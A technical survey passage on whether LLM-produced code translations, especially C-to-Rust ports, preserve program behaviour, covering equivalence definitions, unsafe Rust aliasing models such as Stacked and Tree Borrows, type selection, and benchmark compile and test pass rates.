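# Do Large Language Models Preserve a Program's Behaviour When They Translate Code? The Evidence, and What Unsafe Rust Shows

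## What it means for a translation to preserve a program's behaviour

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it does the same job. Companies have long done this by hand. In *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, Hong and Ryu (2025) mention Twitter's move from Ruby to Scala for speed and reliability, Dropbox's move from Python to Go, and banks that replaced Cobol with Java or C# because the newer languages are easier to maintain. They consider moving away from C the most urgent migration. C programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after freeing it create security vulnerabilities. Memory bugs account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's code. Rust is a newer language that offers similar control and speed for low-level work, and its compiler rejects most programs that could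 make such mistakes.

For decades the standard advice was to leave working code alone. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites Joel Spolsky's warning in 2000 that a rewrite from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, then lists companies that did one in 2026. Large language models (LLMs) have lowered the cost of rewrites. GitHub used its own coding agent to produce 800,000 lines of production Rust, a rewrite that was unaffordable before agents, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Porting Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic owns, from Zig to Rust used about $165,000 of model time at list prices, according to Bun's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026). For small C programs, *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst) reports a cost of about $2 per thousand lines of Rust.

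Checking translated code has not become easier as quickly as producing it has. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, concludes from Anthropic's move of its Messages API from Python to Rust that producing the code is now easier than showing that it works.

### Transpilers, queries, conversations and agents

A transpiler converts source code by fixed rules. C2Rust, the most successful one for C, parses the program with a C compiler's front end and writes Rust that follows it line by line. Its output usually behaves like the original but is hardly safer, because it keeps C's pointers and manual memory management.

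LLMs can produce code that looks like a Rust programmer wrote it. In a single query, the user sends the program with an instruction and accepts the answer. In a conversation, a person or a script compiles the answer, runs tests, and returns the error messages to the model for another attempt. Hong and Ryu sum up most research systems of this sort as split, translate, check, fix. The system cuts the program into functions small enough for the model, translates and checks each one, and repeats the repair until the check succeeds or the budget runs out.

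An agent is an LLM with tools and a goal. It reads files, runs the compiler, decides its own next step and can hand parts of the job to other agents. Schesch and Ernst's system, ACTOR, prompts an agent first to translate a C project and then to test the translation against the original, with no human-written tests. For a library, the agent loads both versions, calls the same functions with the same arguments, and repairs the translation wherever the results differ.

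So the evidence that a translation preserves the program's behaviour can be very different for the same Rust file, depending on how the file was produced. Nobody has run the output of a single query, whereas an agent's output has passed the agent's own tests, though how thorough those are depends on the agent.

### What there is to preserve

Here is a small C function, adapted from one in Hong and Ryu's article:

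```c
struct frac { int num, den; };

int to_int(const struct frac *f, int *out) {
    if (f->den == 0)
        return -1;
    *out = f->num / f->den;
    return 0;
}
```

The function turns a fraction into a whole number. The caller passes the address of the fraction and the address where the answer should go. The function returns 0 on success and −1 if the denominator is zero.

*HEC* (2025), a tool for checking code transformations, gives the simplest definition of equivalence. Two programs $A$ and $B$ are equivalent if their outputs match on every input: $\forall I,\ O_A(I) = O_B(I)$. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as output and how to treat inputs on which the original program has no proper output.

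For output, a good model is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its manual lists as observable every input and output operation the program performs, whether the program ends, and whether it ends normally or on an error. Running time and memory use are excluded. For `to_int`, the effects its caller can observe are the return value, the number stored at `out`, and that `out` is left unchanged when the denominator is zero. A port could easily fail to preserve that last effect by writing a 0 to `out`, and a caller that relied on the old value would then go wrong.

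A translated library also needs to preserve its interface so that existing code can still call it. In Schesch and Ernst's comparison, the tool C2SaferRust rewrote function signatures into a more natural Rust form, and the safer library no longer linked with the C code that was supposed to call it. Performance needs its own measurements, because a port that gives every right answer while using ten times the memory is still equivalent by CompCert's standard.

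Some inputs have no proper output because they trigger undefined behaviour, an operation that the language forbids and that the compiler may assume never happens. If it does happen, the compiled program may do anything. `to_int` has such a case when it divides −2,147,483,648, the most negative 32-bit integer, by −1. The true answer is one larger than the largest integer that fits, and C leaves the result undefined. On an x86 processor, the division instruction stops the program with a fault, while on an ARM processor it returns −2,147,483,648. In Rust, the program is defined to panic, meaning that it stops with an error message. This does not make the Rust version a mistranslation, because C defines no behaviour for it to preserve here.

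Three of ACTOR's failures came from C code with undefined behaviour, including one program that wrote past the end of an array. Schesch and Ernst point out that no Rust program could reliably reproduce what such code does, since that may depend on the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the processor. Compilers may also assume that undefined operations never happen. Lecture notes from MIT describe a compiler that deletes a programmer's safety check on a buffer address because the check could fail only after an undefined operation.

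Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, puts this into a formula. Write $S \Downarrow B$ for "program $S$ runs with observable behaviour $B$". The strictest demand on a source program $S$ and its translation $T$ would be that they have exactly the same behaviours. Leroy rejects it as too strong. C sometimes lets the compiler choose among several orders of evaluation, so the compiled program may legitimately have fewer behaviours than its source. And a compiler may remove a division by zero whose result nobody uses, in which case the translation runs smoothly where the source would have failed. What Leroy proves for CompCert, where both languages are deterministic, is

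$$\forall B \notin \text{Wrong},\quad S \Downarrow B \Rightarrow T \Downarrow B$$

where Wrong is the set of behaviours that involve an undefined operation. Whenever the original does something definite, the translation must do the same thing; elsewhere the translation is free. Leroy wrote this for compilers, but it carries over to ports, and it gives the meaning of semantic equivalence: two programs are semantically equivalent if they show the same observable behaviour on every input for which the original's behaviour is defined.

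Under that definition, a translation must preserve bugs too. A C program can be well defined and still wrong, and a port that corrects it is not equivalent. ACTOR prompts its agent to reproduce incorrect behaviour exactly, but its translations did not always do so. Two C programs in the benchmark split an overlong input line and ran the tail as a new, nonsensical command, while the Rust versions handled the line whole. Schesch and Ernst think the Rust behaviour is arguably better, but the benchmark counted it as a failure, which is correct under the definition above.

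*Heimdall* (2026), a system that ports eBPF programs (small programs that run inside the Linux kernel) from C to Rust, includes exceptions in its definition of equivalence. Its "conditional semantic equivalence" compares the two versions only on inputs for which every call to a kernel helper function succeeds. It also treats uninitialised memory as zero, so a Rust version that clears a buffer still counts as equivalent to a C version that leaked leftover kernel data from it. If the C has a bug that these exceptions don't cover, the only way to claim equivalence is to fix the C before comparing. It is sensible for any port that improves on its source to list the intended differences, because otherwise nobody can tell a fix from a translation error.

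### Rust for readers who have never used it

Rust's memory safety depends on ownership. Each value belongs to exactly one variable, and Rust frees the value when that variable goes out of scope. Assigning a string from `s1` to `s2` moves ownership to `s2`, and the compiler then rejects any use of `s1`. The Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?* explains that if both variables remained valid, both would free the same memory, and a double free can corrupt memory and create a security vulnerability.

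Code that needs a value only for a while borrows it through a reference. A shared reference, written `&T`, allows reading. A mutable reference, `&mut T`, allows writing, and while it is in use it must be the only way to reach its data. There can be many readers or one writer, never both at once. The part of the compiler that enforces this is the borrow checker. With references, the fraction function becomes:

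```rust
struct Frac { num: i32, den: i32 }

fn to_int(f: &Frac, out: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    if f.den == 0 { return -1; }
    *out = f.num / f.den;
    0
}
```

The body is the same as in C, but the signature adds two requirements. During the call, the fraction that `f` points to must not change, and no other pointer may be used to access the integer that `out` points to.

Rust also has raw pointers, `*const T` and `*mut T`, which work like C's. They may be null, may point to memory that no longer exists, and may overlap freely. Any code can create one, but only unsafe code can read or write through it. An unsafe block is a region marked with the keyword `unsafe`, and the Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* lists the five things it permits:

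- dereferencing a raw pointer;
- calling an unsafe function, which includes most C functions reached through a foreign function interface (FFI), the boundary across which one language calls another;
- using a global variable that can change;
- implementing an unsafe trait, a kind of interface with rules that the compiler cannot check;
- reading the fields of a union, a C-style type whose fields share the same memory.

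An unsafe block leaves Rust's other checks in force. Klabnik stresses in *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust* that references inside the block go through the same checks as references outside it. The block makes the programmer, instead of the compiler, responsible for ensuring that the five listed operations follow Rust's rules. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* lists ways to break those rules, including data races between threads, a reference to freed memory, a Boolean that is neither true nor false, and two references that overlap in forbidden ways. Undefined behaviour anywhere affects the whole program, so its effects cross an FFI boundary in both directions.

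Rust code without unsafe blocks can still be badly wrong. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* notes that Rust considers it "safe" to deadlock, leak memory, overflow an integer or delete the production database.

Most Rust programs contain some unsafe code, often deep in a library, behind functions that look ordinary. Such a function is sound if no safe code that calls it can cause undefined behaviour. The textbook chapter *Unsafe Rust*, from amcrypto.jp, describes an unsound method that fetches an item from a list by position without checking the list's length. Safe code that requests item 100 of a three-item list will read memory outside the list. A length check that returns "none" for a bad position fixes this. Both versions pass a test suite that uses only valid positions, so passing tests does not establish soundness, which depends on every call that safe code could make.

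Projects can limit the risk with lints, which are automatic warnings about suspicious patterns that a project can turn into errors or switch off. One setting forbids unsafe code throughout a package. A milder one allows it only in named modules, so reviewers know where to look.

### Five claims of rising strength

People who report a successful translation may mean any of five things:

1. It compiles.
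2. It passes the tests.
3. It agrees with the original on generated inputs.
4. Someone has proved it equivalent to the original, perhaps only within a bound.
5. It is also free of undefined behaviour.

The number of translations that pass can differ widely between these levels of checking. According to Hong and Ryu, Yang and colleagues had Claude 2, a 2023 model, translate 520 functions from competitive programming in an early experiment. The compiler's type check accepted 339 of them, 209 also passed tests on generated inputs, 193 passed a bounded proof, and 15 passed a full one. Today's systems do far better at the lower levels, but that has not by itself narrowed the gaps between levels.

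**Compiling** establishes that the types fit and that the safe parts of the program obey the ownership rules. A version of `to_int` that divides the denominator by the numerator still compiles. When Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR without its validation stage, 337 of 338 translations compiled, but 230 passed the benchmark's tests. Of the 107 that compiled and failed, 92 were build configurations of a single program, the digital signature code SPHINCS+, so the count overstates the number of separate mistakes.

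**Passing the tests** depends on which inputs the tests cover. Suppose `to_int` has two tests: 42/5 should give 8, and a zero denominator should give −1. Hong and Ryu describe `to_int` as rounding down, and a translation that did so literally would pass both. But C's integer division drops the fractional part, so for −7/2 the C function returns −3 and the translation would return −4.

The output a test expects can also differ from what the original program produces. An oracle is whatever decides that an output is correct, and a test suite is a handwritten oracle. In CRUST-Bench, a collection of C projects with Rust tests, one library prints a newline after each entry but its Rust test expects none, so a faithful translation fails. Schesch and Ernst examined 26 projects that ACTOR could pass only after seeing the benchmark's tests, and in 21 of them the tests expected a value that could not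 have come from the C source.

**Agreement on generated inputs** uses the original program as the oracle. This method, called differential testing, runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Since nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand, a machine can try millions of cases, and the rounding error above would show up within the first few negative numbers. Rarer errors can go undetected. For example, a port that removes the signs, divides, and puts the sign back is right for every numerator except −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value does not fit in 32 bits. In an optimised build, Rust's `abs` function returns that number unchanged, so dividing by 2 and restoring the sign gives 1,073,741,824, where C gives −1,073,741,824. A test of a million uniformly random numerators would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that number, but a generator that deliberately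 tries extreme values would find it at once.

Papers use "equivalence" loosely at this level. *C2RustXW* (2026), which feeds output differences back to an LLM, describes its repair loop as running until it reaches semantic equivalence or a preset limit, but the loop can establish only that the two programs agree on the inputs it tried.

A proof covers every input, including the awkward numerator. Many tools prove less, because they follow loops only for a fixed number of rounds. `to_int` has no loop, so this limit doesn't affect it. For a function that adds up a list of fractions, though, a proof limited to four rounds doesn't cover a list of five. Full proofs are harder to get, and failing to find one is only weak evidence of an error. Leroy notes that equivalence is undecidable in general, so any automatic checker must sometimes fail to verify a correct translation. The fall from 193 to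 15 in Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore does not mean that 178 functions were wrong.

A finished proof is about mathematical models of the two languages. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) looked for places in CompCert where errors could still lead to wrong code, and the models of the source and target languages were among them. CompCert's theorem also covers only programs that execute without undefined behaviour.

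**Freedom from undefined behaviour** is a separate demand because a translation can add undefined behaviour that the original did not have. A C programmer who no longer needs the denominator might store the answer on top of it, with the call `to_int(&q, &q.den)`. In C this is legal and well defined, since the function reads both fields before it writes. Rust's borrow checker rejects the direct equivalent, because the two references overlap. A translator, human or machine, can get past it with a raw pointer:

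```rust
let p: *mut Frac = &mut q;
unsafe { to_int(&*p, &mut (*p).den) };
```

This code compiles but has undefined behaviour. A reference passed to a function counts as in use for the whole call, and the memory behind a shared reference must not change during that time, but here the function changes it. Tests and generated inputs find nothing, because the code will very likely give the right answer on every input when built with today's compilers. A proof that models references as plain addresses would also succeed. The fault is in the unsafe block; `to_int` is sound, because no safe code could have called it this way.

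The consequences can appear later. The Rust compiler passes the guarantees in a function's signature to its optimiser, partly through an attribute called `noalias`, and the optimiser may then reuse an old copy of `f.den` instead of reading it again. If someone adds a line to `to_int` that reads the denominator after the write, the program can start to give wrong answers even though the new line is correct.

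Even this strongest claim is not fully precise. The Rust Project states that no formal model yet defines what unsafe code may do, and that the exact aliasing rules, which govern when two pointers may reach the same memory, are undecided. Tools such as Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour on the paths it executes, therefore have to use a candidate version of those rules.

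## Theory: how a line-by-line port into Rust can change what a program does

In C, two `int` pointers passed to a function may hold the same address, and the compiler must produce code that works when they do. Zig's ordinary pointers behave the same way. A programmer who knows that two pointers never overlap can promise this to the compiler with the keyword `restrict` in C or `noalias` in Zig. In Rust, every mutable reference carries that promise automatically. A port that turns `int *` into `&mut i32` therefore adds a promise that the original author never made. If the program breaks it, the port can give different results from the original even though the two match line by line.

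### From a mutable reference to a skipped read

This C function writes through two pointers and returns what the first one points to:

```c
int store_both(int *a, int *b) {
    *a = 10;
    *b = 20;
    return *a;
}
```

`store_both` returns 10 when its arguments point to two different integers. When both point to the same integer, as in `store_both(&n, &n)`, the second write replaces the first and the function returns 20. C defines both results, so an equivalent translation has to reproduce both.

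A Rust version that takes raw pointers does reproduce both. Most Rust programmers would prefer references:

```rust
fn store_both(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *a = 10;
    *b = 20;
    *a
}
```

The body is the same, but the compiler now has more information, which it uses as follows:

1. It translates the function into the intermediate language of LLVM, the optimiser and code generator that Rust shares with the C compiler Clang. On each of the two parameters it puts the attribute `noalias`. Roughly, this means that if anything changes the memory behind the pointer during the call, every access to that memory goes through that pointer.
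2. The optimiser reaches the last line, which reads `*a`, and checks whether anything could have changed the value since the function wrote 10 there. The only candidate is `*b = 20`, and `noalias` rules it out.
3. The value must still be 10, so the optimiser deletes the read and returns 10 directly. If the function had stored a computed value, the optimiser could have kept it in a processor register and returned it from there.

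On an x86 processor, the raw-pointer version compiles to something like this, where `rdi` holds the address `a` and `rsi` the address `b`:

```
mov  dword ptr [rdi], 10
mov  dword ptr [rsi], 20
mov  eax, dword ptr [rdi]    ; read a again
ret
```

In the version with references, the third instruction becomes `mov eax, 10`. If a caller manages to pass two references to the same integer, the function returns 10 while the integer holds 20.

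Rust's developers want to keep this optimisation. As Jung, Dang and colleagues explain in *Stacked Borrows* (2020), a C compiler that sees only this function can assume nothing about whether the pointers overlap. To find out, it would have to analyse the whole program, which may take too much computation, or be impossible if part of the program is missing. In Rust, the types in the function's signature give the compiler this information.

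### How an unsafe cast creates the illegal pair

Safe Rust rejects the call `store_both(&mut n, &mut n)`. A cast through a raw pointer gets past the check:

```rust
let mut n = 0;
let p = &mut n as *mut i32;
let r = unsafe { store_both(&mut *p, &mut *p) };
```

The second line makes a mutable reference to `n` and converts it into a raw pointer. In the third line, `&mut *p` converts the raw pointer back into a mutable reference, and the code does this twice. The borrow checker does not track raw pointers, so it accepts both conversions.

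Translating one function at a time can produce the same problem as these three lines, though nobody would write them deliberately in a port. The translator gives `store_both` reference parameters because they look natural in Rust. The callers still hold raw pointers from some C-style structure and convert them at the call, with `store_both(&mut *node.left, &mut *node.right)`. Each function looks reasonable by itself. The call is illegal only in runs where `left` and `right` point to the same integer, and a test suite may never produce such a run.

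Even a test that does produce one will probably pass in a debug build, the unoptimised build used during development. Without the optimisation, the machine code reads `*a` from memory again and returns 20, as the C program does. *Tree Borrows* (Villani, Hostert and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with the values 13 and 20. The program prints 20 without optimisation and would print 13 with it.

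A port can also pass all its tests and then start to return wrong answers after a compiler upgrade, with no change to its source code. When Jung and colleagues ran their own variant in 2020, an optimised build with Rust 1.35 still gave the answer a C programmer would expect. By 2025, according to Villani and colleagues, the Rust compiler performed this kind of optimisation.

The program has undefined behaviour whether or not the optimiser takes advantage of it. Even translating a global variable can introduce undefined behaviour. The literal translation of a C global is Rust's `static mut`, a global that any function may change. The Rust Project's *Disallow references to static mut* warns that creating a reference to such a variable in violation of the aliasing rules is undefined behaviour, even if the program never reads or writes through it. The 2024 edition of Rust turns a lint against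 references to `static mut` variables into an error by default. For code that cannot avoid a mutable global, the document recommends a raw pointer made with `&raw mut`, which does not create a reference.

How long the promise lasts also matters. A reference passed to a function has to stay exclusive until the function returns, including while it calls other code. Villani and colleagues illustrate this with a function like the following:

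```rust
fn update(x: &mut i32, callback: impl Fn()) {
    *x = 13;
    callback();
    *x = 20;
}
```

Suppose the integer holds 42 before the call, and the callback prints it through its own pointer. The C equivalent prints 13. In Rust, the optimiser may assume that only `x` can reach this memory during the call, so the 13 can't be read before the 20 overwrites it. It may then delete the first write, and the program prints 42. Event-driven programs contain many callbacks that access an object while another function is changing it. C and Zig permit this, so anyone porting such a program to Rust has to check for it in every function that receives a mutable reference. Auditors have since confirmed aliasing errors in the machine code of Bun's port.

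The same rule applies to references stored inside other values. Under the Rust Project's outline of the aliasing principles, a mutable reference in a private field of a structure must remain exclusive while values of that structure are live. A C structure can safely store a pointer to a shared counter, but if a Rust structure stores a `&mut` to the same counter, no other code may access the counter while the structure is live.

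### One allocation, two owners

Ownership causes a similar problem. In C and Zig, a program frees memory only where the programmer wrote a call to free it, whereas Rust frees memory when its owner goes out of scope. The simplest owning value in Rust is `Box<i32>`, a pointer to one integer on the heap.

A C program may copy a pointer with `int *second = first;` and later call `free(first)` once. Suppose the port makes both variables boxes. After a plain assignment, the compiler would reject any later use of `first`. To keep both usable, as in C, the translator copies the raw bytes:

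```rust
let first: Box<i32> = Box::new(7);
let second: Box<i32> = unsafe { std::ptr::read(&first) };
```

This compiles. Both boxes now hold the same address, say 5000, and each will free it. Memory allocators often notice two frees of one address in a row and stop the program, so a test might catch that case. The error is harder to find if time passes between them:

1. `second` goes out of scope and frees address 5000.
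2. Another part of the program asks for memory, receives address 5000, and stores 99 there.
3. `first` goes out of scope and frees address 5000 again, although the 99 is still in use.
4. A third part of the program asks for memory, also receives address 5000, and stores 3. The 99 has become 3.

The wrong value appears in code unrelated to either box, well after the program first broke Rust's rules. Those rules treat a box much like a mutable reference for aliasing, so two boxes for one allocation conflict as soon as the program uses both. And because a box must never point to freed memory, merely passing `first` to a function after step 1 is undefined behaviour. To preserve the C program's behaviour, the port needs either one box, with a raw pointer in place of the other, or a type that counts its owners and frees the memory when the last one is dropped.

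### Stacked Borrows

It would be convenient if the rule were simply that two mutable references to the same memory may never exist. Safe Rust itself violates that:

```rust
let mut n = 42;
let first = &mut n;
let second = &mut *first;
*second = 12;
println!("{first}");    // prints 12
```

Here `second` is a reborrow, because the program made it from `first` and does not use `first` while `second` is in use. Any precise rule has to allow this, forbid the pair that came from the raw pointer, and still allow enough unsafe code for people to build useful data structures. Researchers have proposed two such rules in detail, and both describe what happens at each memory access as the program runs.

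Jung and colleagues proposed Stacked Borrows. Every reference gets a tag, and every memory location has a stack of tags for the references that may currently access it. A new reference's tag goes above the tag of the reference it came from. Using a reference removes the incompatible tags above its own. A program that uses a reference whose tag is no longer on the stack has undefined behaviour.

In the reborrow example, the stack is `n`, `first`, `second`. Writing through `second` is fine, and printing `first` then removes `second`, which the program never uses again. In the call to `store_both`, the stack starts as `n`, `p`. The first conversion puts `a` on top. The second conversion uses `p` to make `b`, and this removes `a` and leaves `n`, `p`, `b`. The function then uses `a`, which is no longer on the stack.

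To check that the rule forbids enough, the team proved in the Coq proof assistant that several optimisations, including the one in `store_both`, are correct for every program that follows it. To check that it does not forbid too much, they added it to Miri and ran the tests for the parts of Rust's standard library that do not depend on an operating system. Most tests passed unchanged. Rust's developers considered nearly all of the few violations to be real bugs and fixed them.

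### Tree Borrows

Stacked Borrows rejects a lot of the unsafe code found in real programs, and it rules out a basic compiler optimisation, swapping two adjacent reads. Villani and colleagues replaced the stack with a tree. Each reference is a child of the one it came from and has a state, which changes as the program accesses the memory. An access is local to a reference if it goes through that reference or one of its descendants, and foreign otherwise.

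| State | Local read | Local write | Foreign read | Foreign write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | stays Reserved | becomes Unique | stays Reserved | becomes Disabled |
| Unique | stays Unique | stays Unique | becomes Frozen | becomes Disabled |
| Frozen | stays Frozen | undefined behaviour | stays Frozen | becomes Disabled |
| Disabled | undefined behaviour | undefined behaviour | stays Disabled | stays Disabled |

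A mutable reference starts as Reserved and a shared reference as Frozen. A raw pointer has no separate state and shares that of the reference it came from. If the two writes of `store_both` were written directly in the caller, `*a = 10` would make `a` Unique and `b` Disabled, and `*b = 20` would then be undefined behaviour. Function arguments have extra protection, which makes any access that would disable an argument during the call undefined behaviour immediately. In the real call, the undefined behaviour therefore occurs at `*a = 10`. The same protection forbids the callback from reading the integer without going through `update`'s reference.

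The two models disagree about a very common C habit, which is to take the address of an array's first element and walk from there:

```rust
let mut v = [0, 0];
let p = &mut v[0] as *mut i32;
unsafe { *p.add(1) = 1; }
```

This is undefined behaviour under Stacked Borrows, because a pointer derived from a reference to one element may access only that element. Tree Borrows sets no such limit in advance and accepts the code, which leaves `v` as `[0, 1]`. A translator can satisfy both models by getting the pointer from the whole array with `v.as_mut_ptr()`.

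Less often, the disagreement runs the other way. This is a literal translation of some unremarkable C, in which a program writes to a variable through a pointer, reads the variable by name, and writes through the pointer again:

```rust
let mut n = 0;
let p = &mut n as *mut i32;
unsafe { *p = 1; }
let seen = n;
unsafe { *p = 2; }
```

According to the table, the first write makes `p` Unique, the foreign read of `n` makes `p` Frozen, and the second write is undefined behaviour. Stacked Borrows accepts the code, but according to Villani and colleagues this may be only an accidental result of an exception that its designers made for a similar pattern. Making the pointer with `&raw mut n` solves the problem because it creates no separate reference.

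To find out how often the models differ in practice, the team ran the tests of about 30,000 of the most downloaded Rust libraries in Miri. They excluded tests that failed, took too long, used features Miri lacks or had some other kind of undefined behaviour. Of the 460,182 remaining tests, 6,568 violated Stacked Borrows and 3,023 violated Tree Borrows, which is 54% fewer. Only 31 tests passed under Stacked Borrows but failed under Tree Borrows.

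These tests had all passed before Miri began to check aliasing, so about one test in 150 ran correctly while breaking even the more lenient model. Experienced Rust programmers had written most of the libraries, some with Miri's help, and most of the libraries contain no unsafe code. There is no reason to expect a lower rate in a port full of converted C pointers.

Neither model is an official part of Rust. *From Stacks to Trees*, a 2023 blog post about Tree Borrows, calls Stacked Borrows "just one proposal". The Rust Project's *Miri* documentation labels the checks for both models experimental and offers Tree Borrows as an optional alternative. The Rust Project's *BorrowSanitizer*, a proposal for 2026, calls Tree Borrows Rust's latest aliasing model, which suggests that the project is moving toward it. An older version of the language reference tied references and boxes directly to LLVM's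 `noalias` rules, but the Rust Project has since replaced that wording with general principles.

For someone checking a port, a violation of Tree Borrows is more serious than a violation of Stacked Borrows alone. Villani and colleagues know of no aliasing optimisation in today's compiler that depends on rules stricter than Tree Borrows, so code that only Stacked Borrows rejects probably works at present. It may later break, because the final rules could be stricter than either model in some respect.

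### How many C pointers can become references

A translator can avoid all these problems by keeping every pointer raw, as C2Rust does, but then the port gains almost none of Rust's safety. The alternative is to find the pointers that can be references. Emre, Boyland and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*, measured how well an automatic method does this.

The tool Laertes starts from C2Rust's output. It optimistically turns raw pointers into references, runs the Rust compiler, reads the errors, changes back the pointers that caused them, and repeats until the program compiles. It can only try this on pointers whose sole problem is missing information about who owns the data and how long it lives. A pointer used in arithmetic, for example, has to stay raw. In 14 C programs with 8,537 pointers, only 641 were eligible, and Laertes made 464 of them safe.

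That success rate of 72% fell to 12% when Emre and colleagues artificially removed the other obstacles, although earlier work had concluded that the method would do well without them. They replaced each troublesome operation with a stand-in that keeps the relationships between pointers but not the program's results. For instance, "move this pointer forward by `i`" became "look at `i`, then return the pointer unchanged". The altered programs no longer work, but the compiler's ownership and lifetime checks apply to them as before, and every pointer is eligible. Laertes made 987 of the 8,537 pointers safe.

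This is because one raw pointer can force others to be raw. If a program contains `z = y` and `z = x`, all three variables must have the same type, so if `x` has to be a raw pointer, `y` and `z` do too. In the terminal program tmux, the largest in the study, four such pointers are enough to keep 85% of the 4,635 pointers raw. A library of financial indicators did worst, with 18 of 866 pointers made safe, because it calls hundreds of functions through one global table and their types must all match.

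A cast can stop raw pointers from spreading. If the program converts `y` to a raw pointer only when assigning it to `z`, `y` itself can remain a reference. Emre and colleagues built two versions of this. The cautious version makes sure that the program doesn't use the reference again after the conversion, and it raised the share of safe pointers from 12% to 21%. The naive version inserts casts wherever they help. It scores higher on this measure, at 24%, but it can leave a reference and a raw pointer to the same memory in use together, which may add undefined behaviour to a program that had none.

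The 21% limit applies only to translations that keep the original program's structure. The study did not consider redesigns that a programmer or an LLM might choose, such as replacing global variables with locked ones or C functions with Rust libraries. It also found that much of the spread from one pointer to others happens because type checking is imprecise. With the most precise analysis the team tried, 93% of the pointers in tmux could each affect no more than 1% of the others, compared with 7% under a model of Rust's type checker. That analysis took 25 hours, and using its results would require duplicating functions and data structures to give safe and unsafe uses separate types.

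### Choosing types for the whole program

In *&INATOR*, Chen, Coughlin and Bond (2026) ask which Rust types a C program's functions and data structures should have, before anyone translates the code inside them. They call a set of types correct if some safe Rust program using them behaves as the C program does, and precise if no other correct set has less overhead.

A correct choice is always available, at least on paper. Any C pointer can become `Rc<RefCell<T>>`. The `Rc` part lets several owners share a value and frees it when the last one goes. The `RefCell` part moves the borrow checker's rule of many readers or one writer from compile time to run time, and the program panics if it breaks the rule. With this type, `store_both` can handle the case where both arguments are the same integer:

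```rust
fn store_both(a: &RefCell<i32>, b: &RefCell<i32>) -> i32 {
    *a.borrow_mut() = 10;
    *b.borrow_mut() = 20;
    *a.borrow()
}
```

Each line borrows the integer, uses it and gives it back, so the function returns 20 just as in C, with no unsafe code, but every access requires a check. If the caller instead borrowed both arguments for the whole call, the second borrow would panic, and the port would crash where the original returned 20. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee excludes such panics, as well as memory leaks, which occur when values with shared owners point to one another in a circle.

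Choosing a type with less runtime overhead than `Rc<RefCell<T>>` requires knowledge of the whole program. In one of their examples, a linked list has a field `next` that points to the following node. The main function keeps a pointer to the list and another to its second node, and changes the data through both. Because of the pointer to the second node, the field has to be `Rc<RefCell<Node>>`, and a function that changes the list has to accept a shared reference instead of a mutable one. That pointer doesn't appear in the list's own functions, so a translator given only those functions would reasonably give each node sole ownership of the next. The main function would then either fail to compile or compile only with an unsafe cast.

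Their tool expresses Rust's rules and the C program's behaviour as logical constraints and passes them to a solver. On several programs from CRUST-Bench it chose correct and precise types almost every time. It leaves the function bodies for an LLM, a transpiler or a person to translate. It also takes several hours on programs of a few thousand lines and does not yet support threads, unions or function pointers, all of which are common in the system software that people most want to move to Rust. CRUST-Bench supplies handwritten interfaces, so a high score there does not show that a translator can write them.

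Even when the types are right, someone still has to show that the new function bodies do what the old ones did, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Such an algorithm could compare a program that prints 1 with a program that first runs some silent computation and then prints 1. The two are equivalent exactly when the computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computation, whether it finishes.

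## Benchmarks: how often LLM translations compile and pass tests

Researchers usually have a model translate a fixed set of programs, called a benchmark, and count how many translations compile and how many pass a set of tests. This is easier than measuring equivalence.

On small programs, the best current scores are close to perfect. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) translate 515 C programs from the public collection xCodeEval into Rust. Of the translations, 99.0% compiled and 96.3% gave the right output. Whole libraries are harder to translate correctly. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex translate 20 complex C projects and gave them the compiler's error messages. About 98%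 of the output compiled, and 62% passed the tests.

### The early record

In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Pan and colleagues had LLMs translate 1,700 code samples among C, C++, Go, Java and Python. The share of correct translations ranged from 2.1% for the weakest model to 47.3% for the best. The team sorted the failures into 15 categories of bug.

Newer models have exceeded those success rates. Luo and colleagues ran several generations of models on the same 515 programs. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 69.5% right, and sixteen months later GPT-5.4-mini got more than 96% right.

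A failed translation does not compile, stops with an error while running, or finishes with a wrong answer. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) counts the three separately. In one of its tables, the best of 14 models succeeded on 61.0% of programs. Of its translations, 17.4% did not compile, 12.8% failed while running, and 8.7% gave wrong output, so about a quarter of those that compiled were wrong. For the two weakest models in that table, more than 97% of translations did not compile, so very few could fail in the other two ways.

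Researchers then moved from single functions to whole projects. AlphaTrans translated ten Java repositories into Python, and later benchmarks are larger. *f2x50* (2026), a benchmark for translating Fortran projects into other languages, lists RepoTransBench, with 1,897 repository samples in 13 language pairs, and RepoMod-Bench, with 21 repositories totalling 1.6 million lines. AlphaTrans translated the projects' own tests together with the code, which makes its results hard to interpret because a test may fail through its own bad translation or pass because it lost the line that checked the result. RepoMod-Bench keeps its tests hidden and runs them through the program's interface, so they apply however the new version works inside.

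Recent systems pass nearly all the tests on projects of this kind. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among agents with eight specialised roles, and its Python translations of Java projects passed 1,166 of 1,180 tests. Translations by ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent system, passed 1,029 with the same model. On a set of C-to-Rust projects, CodeMeepo's translations passed all 63 tests and ReCodeAgent's passed 47.

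### C to Rust: what compiler feedback can fix

*CRUST-Bench* (2025) supplies the Rust interfaces and the tests, so the model has to write only the function bodies. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 15 of the 100 projects in a single attempt.

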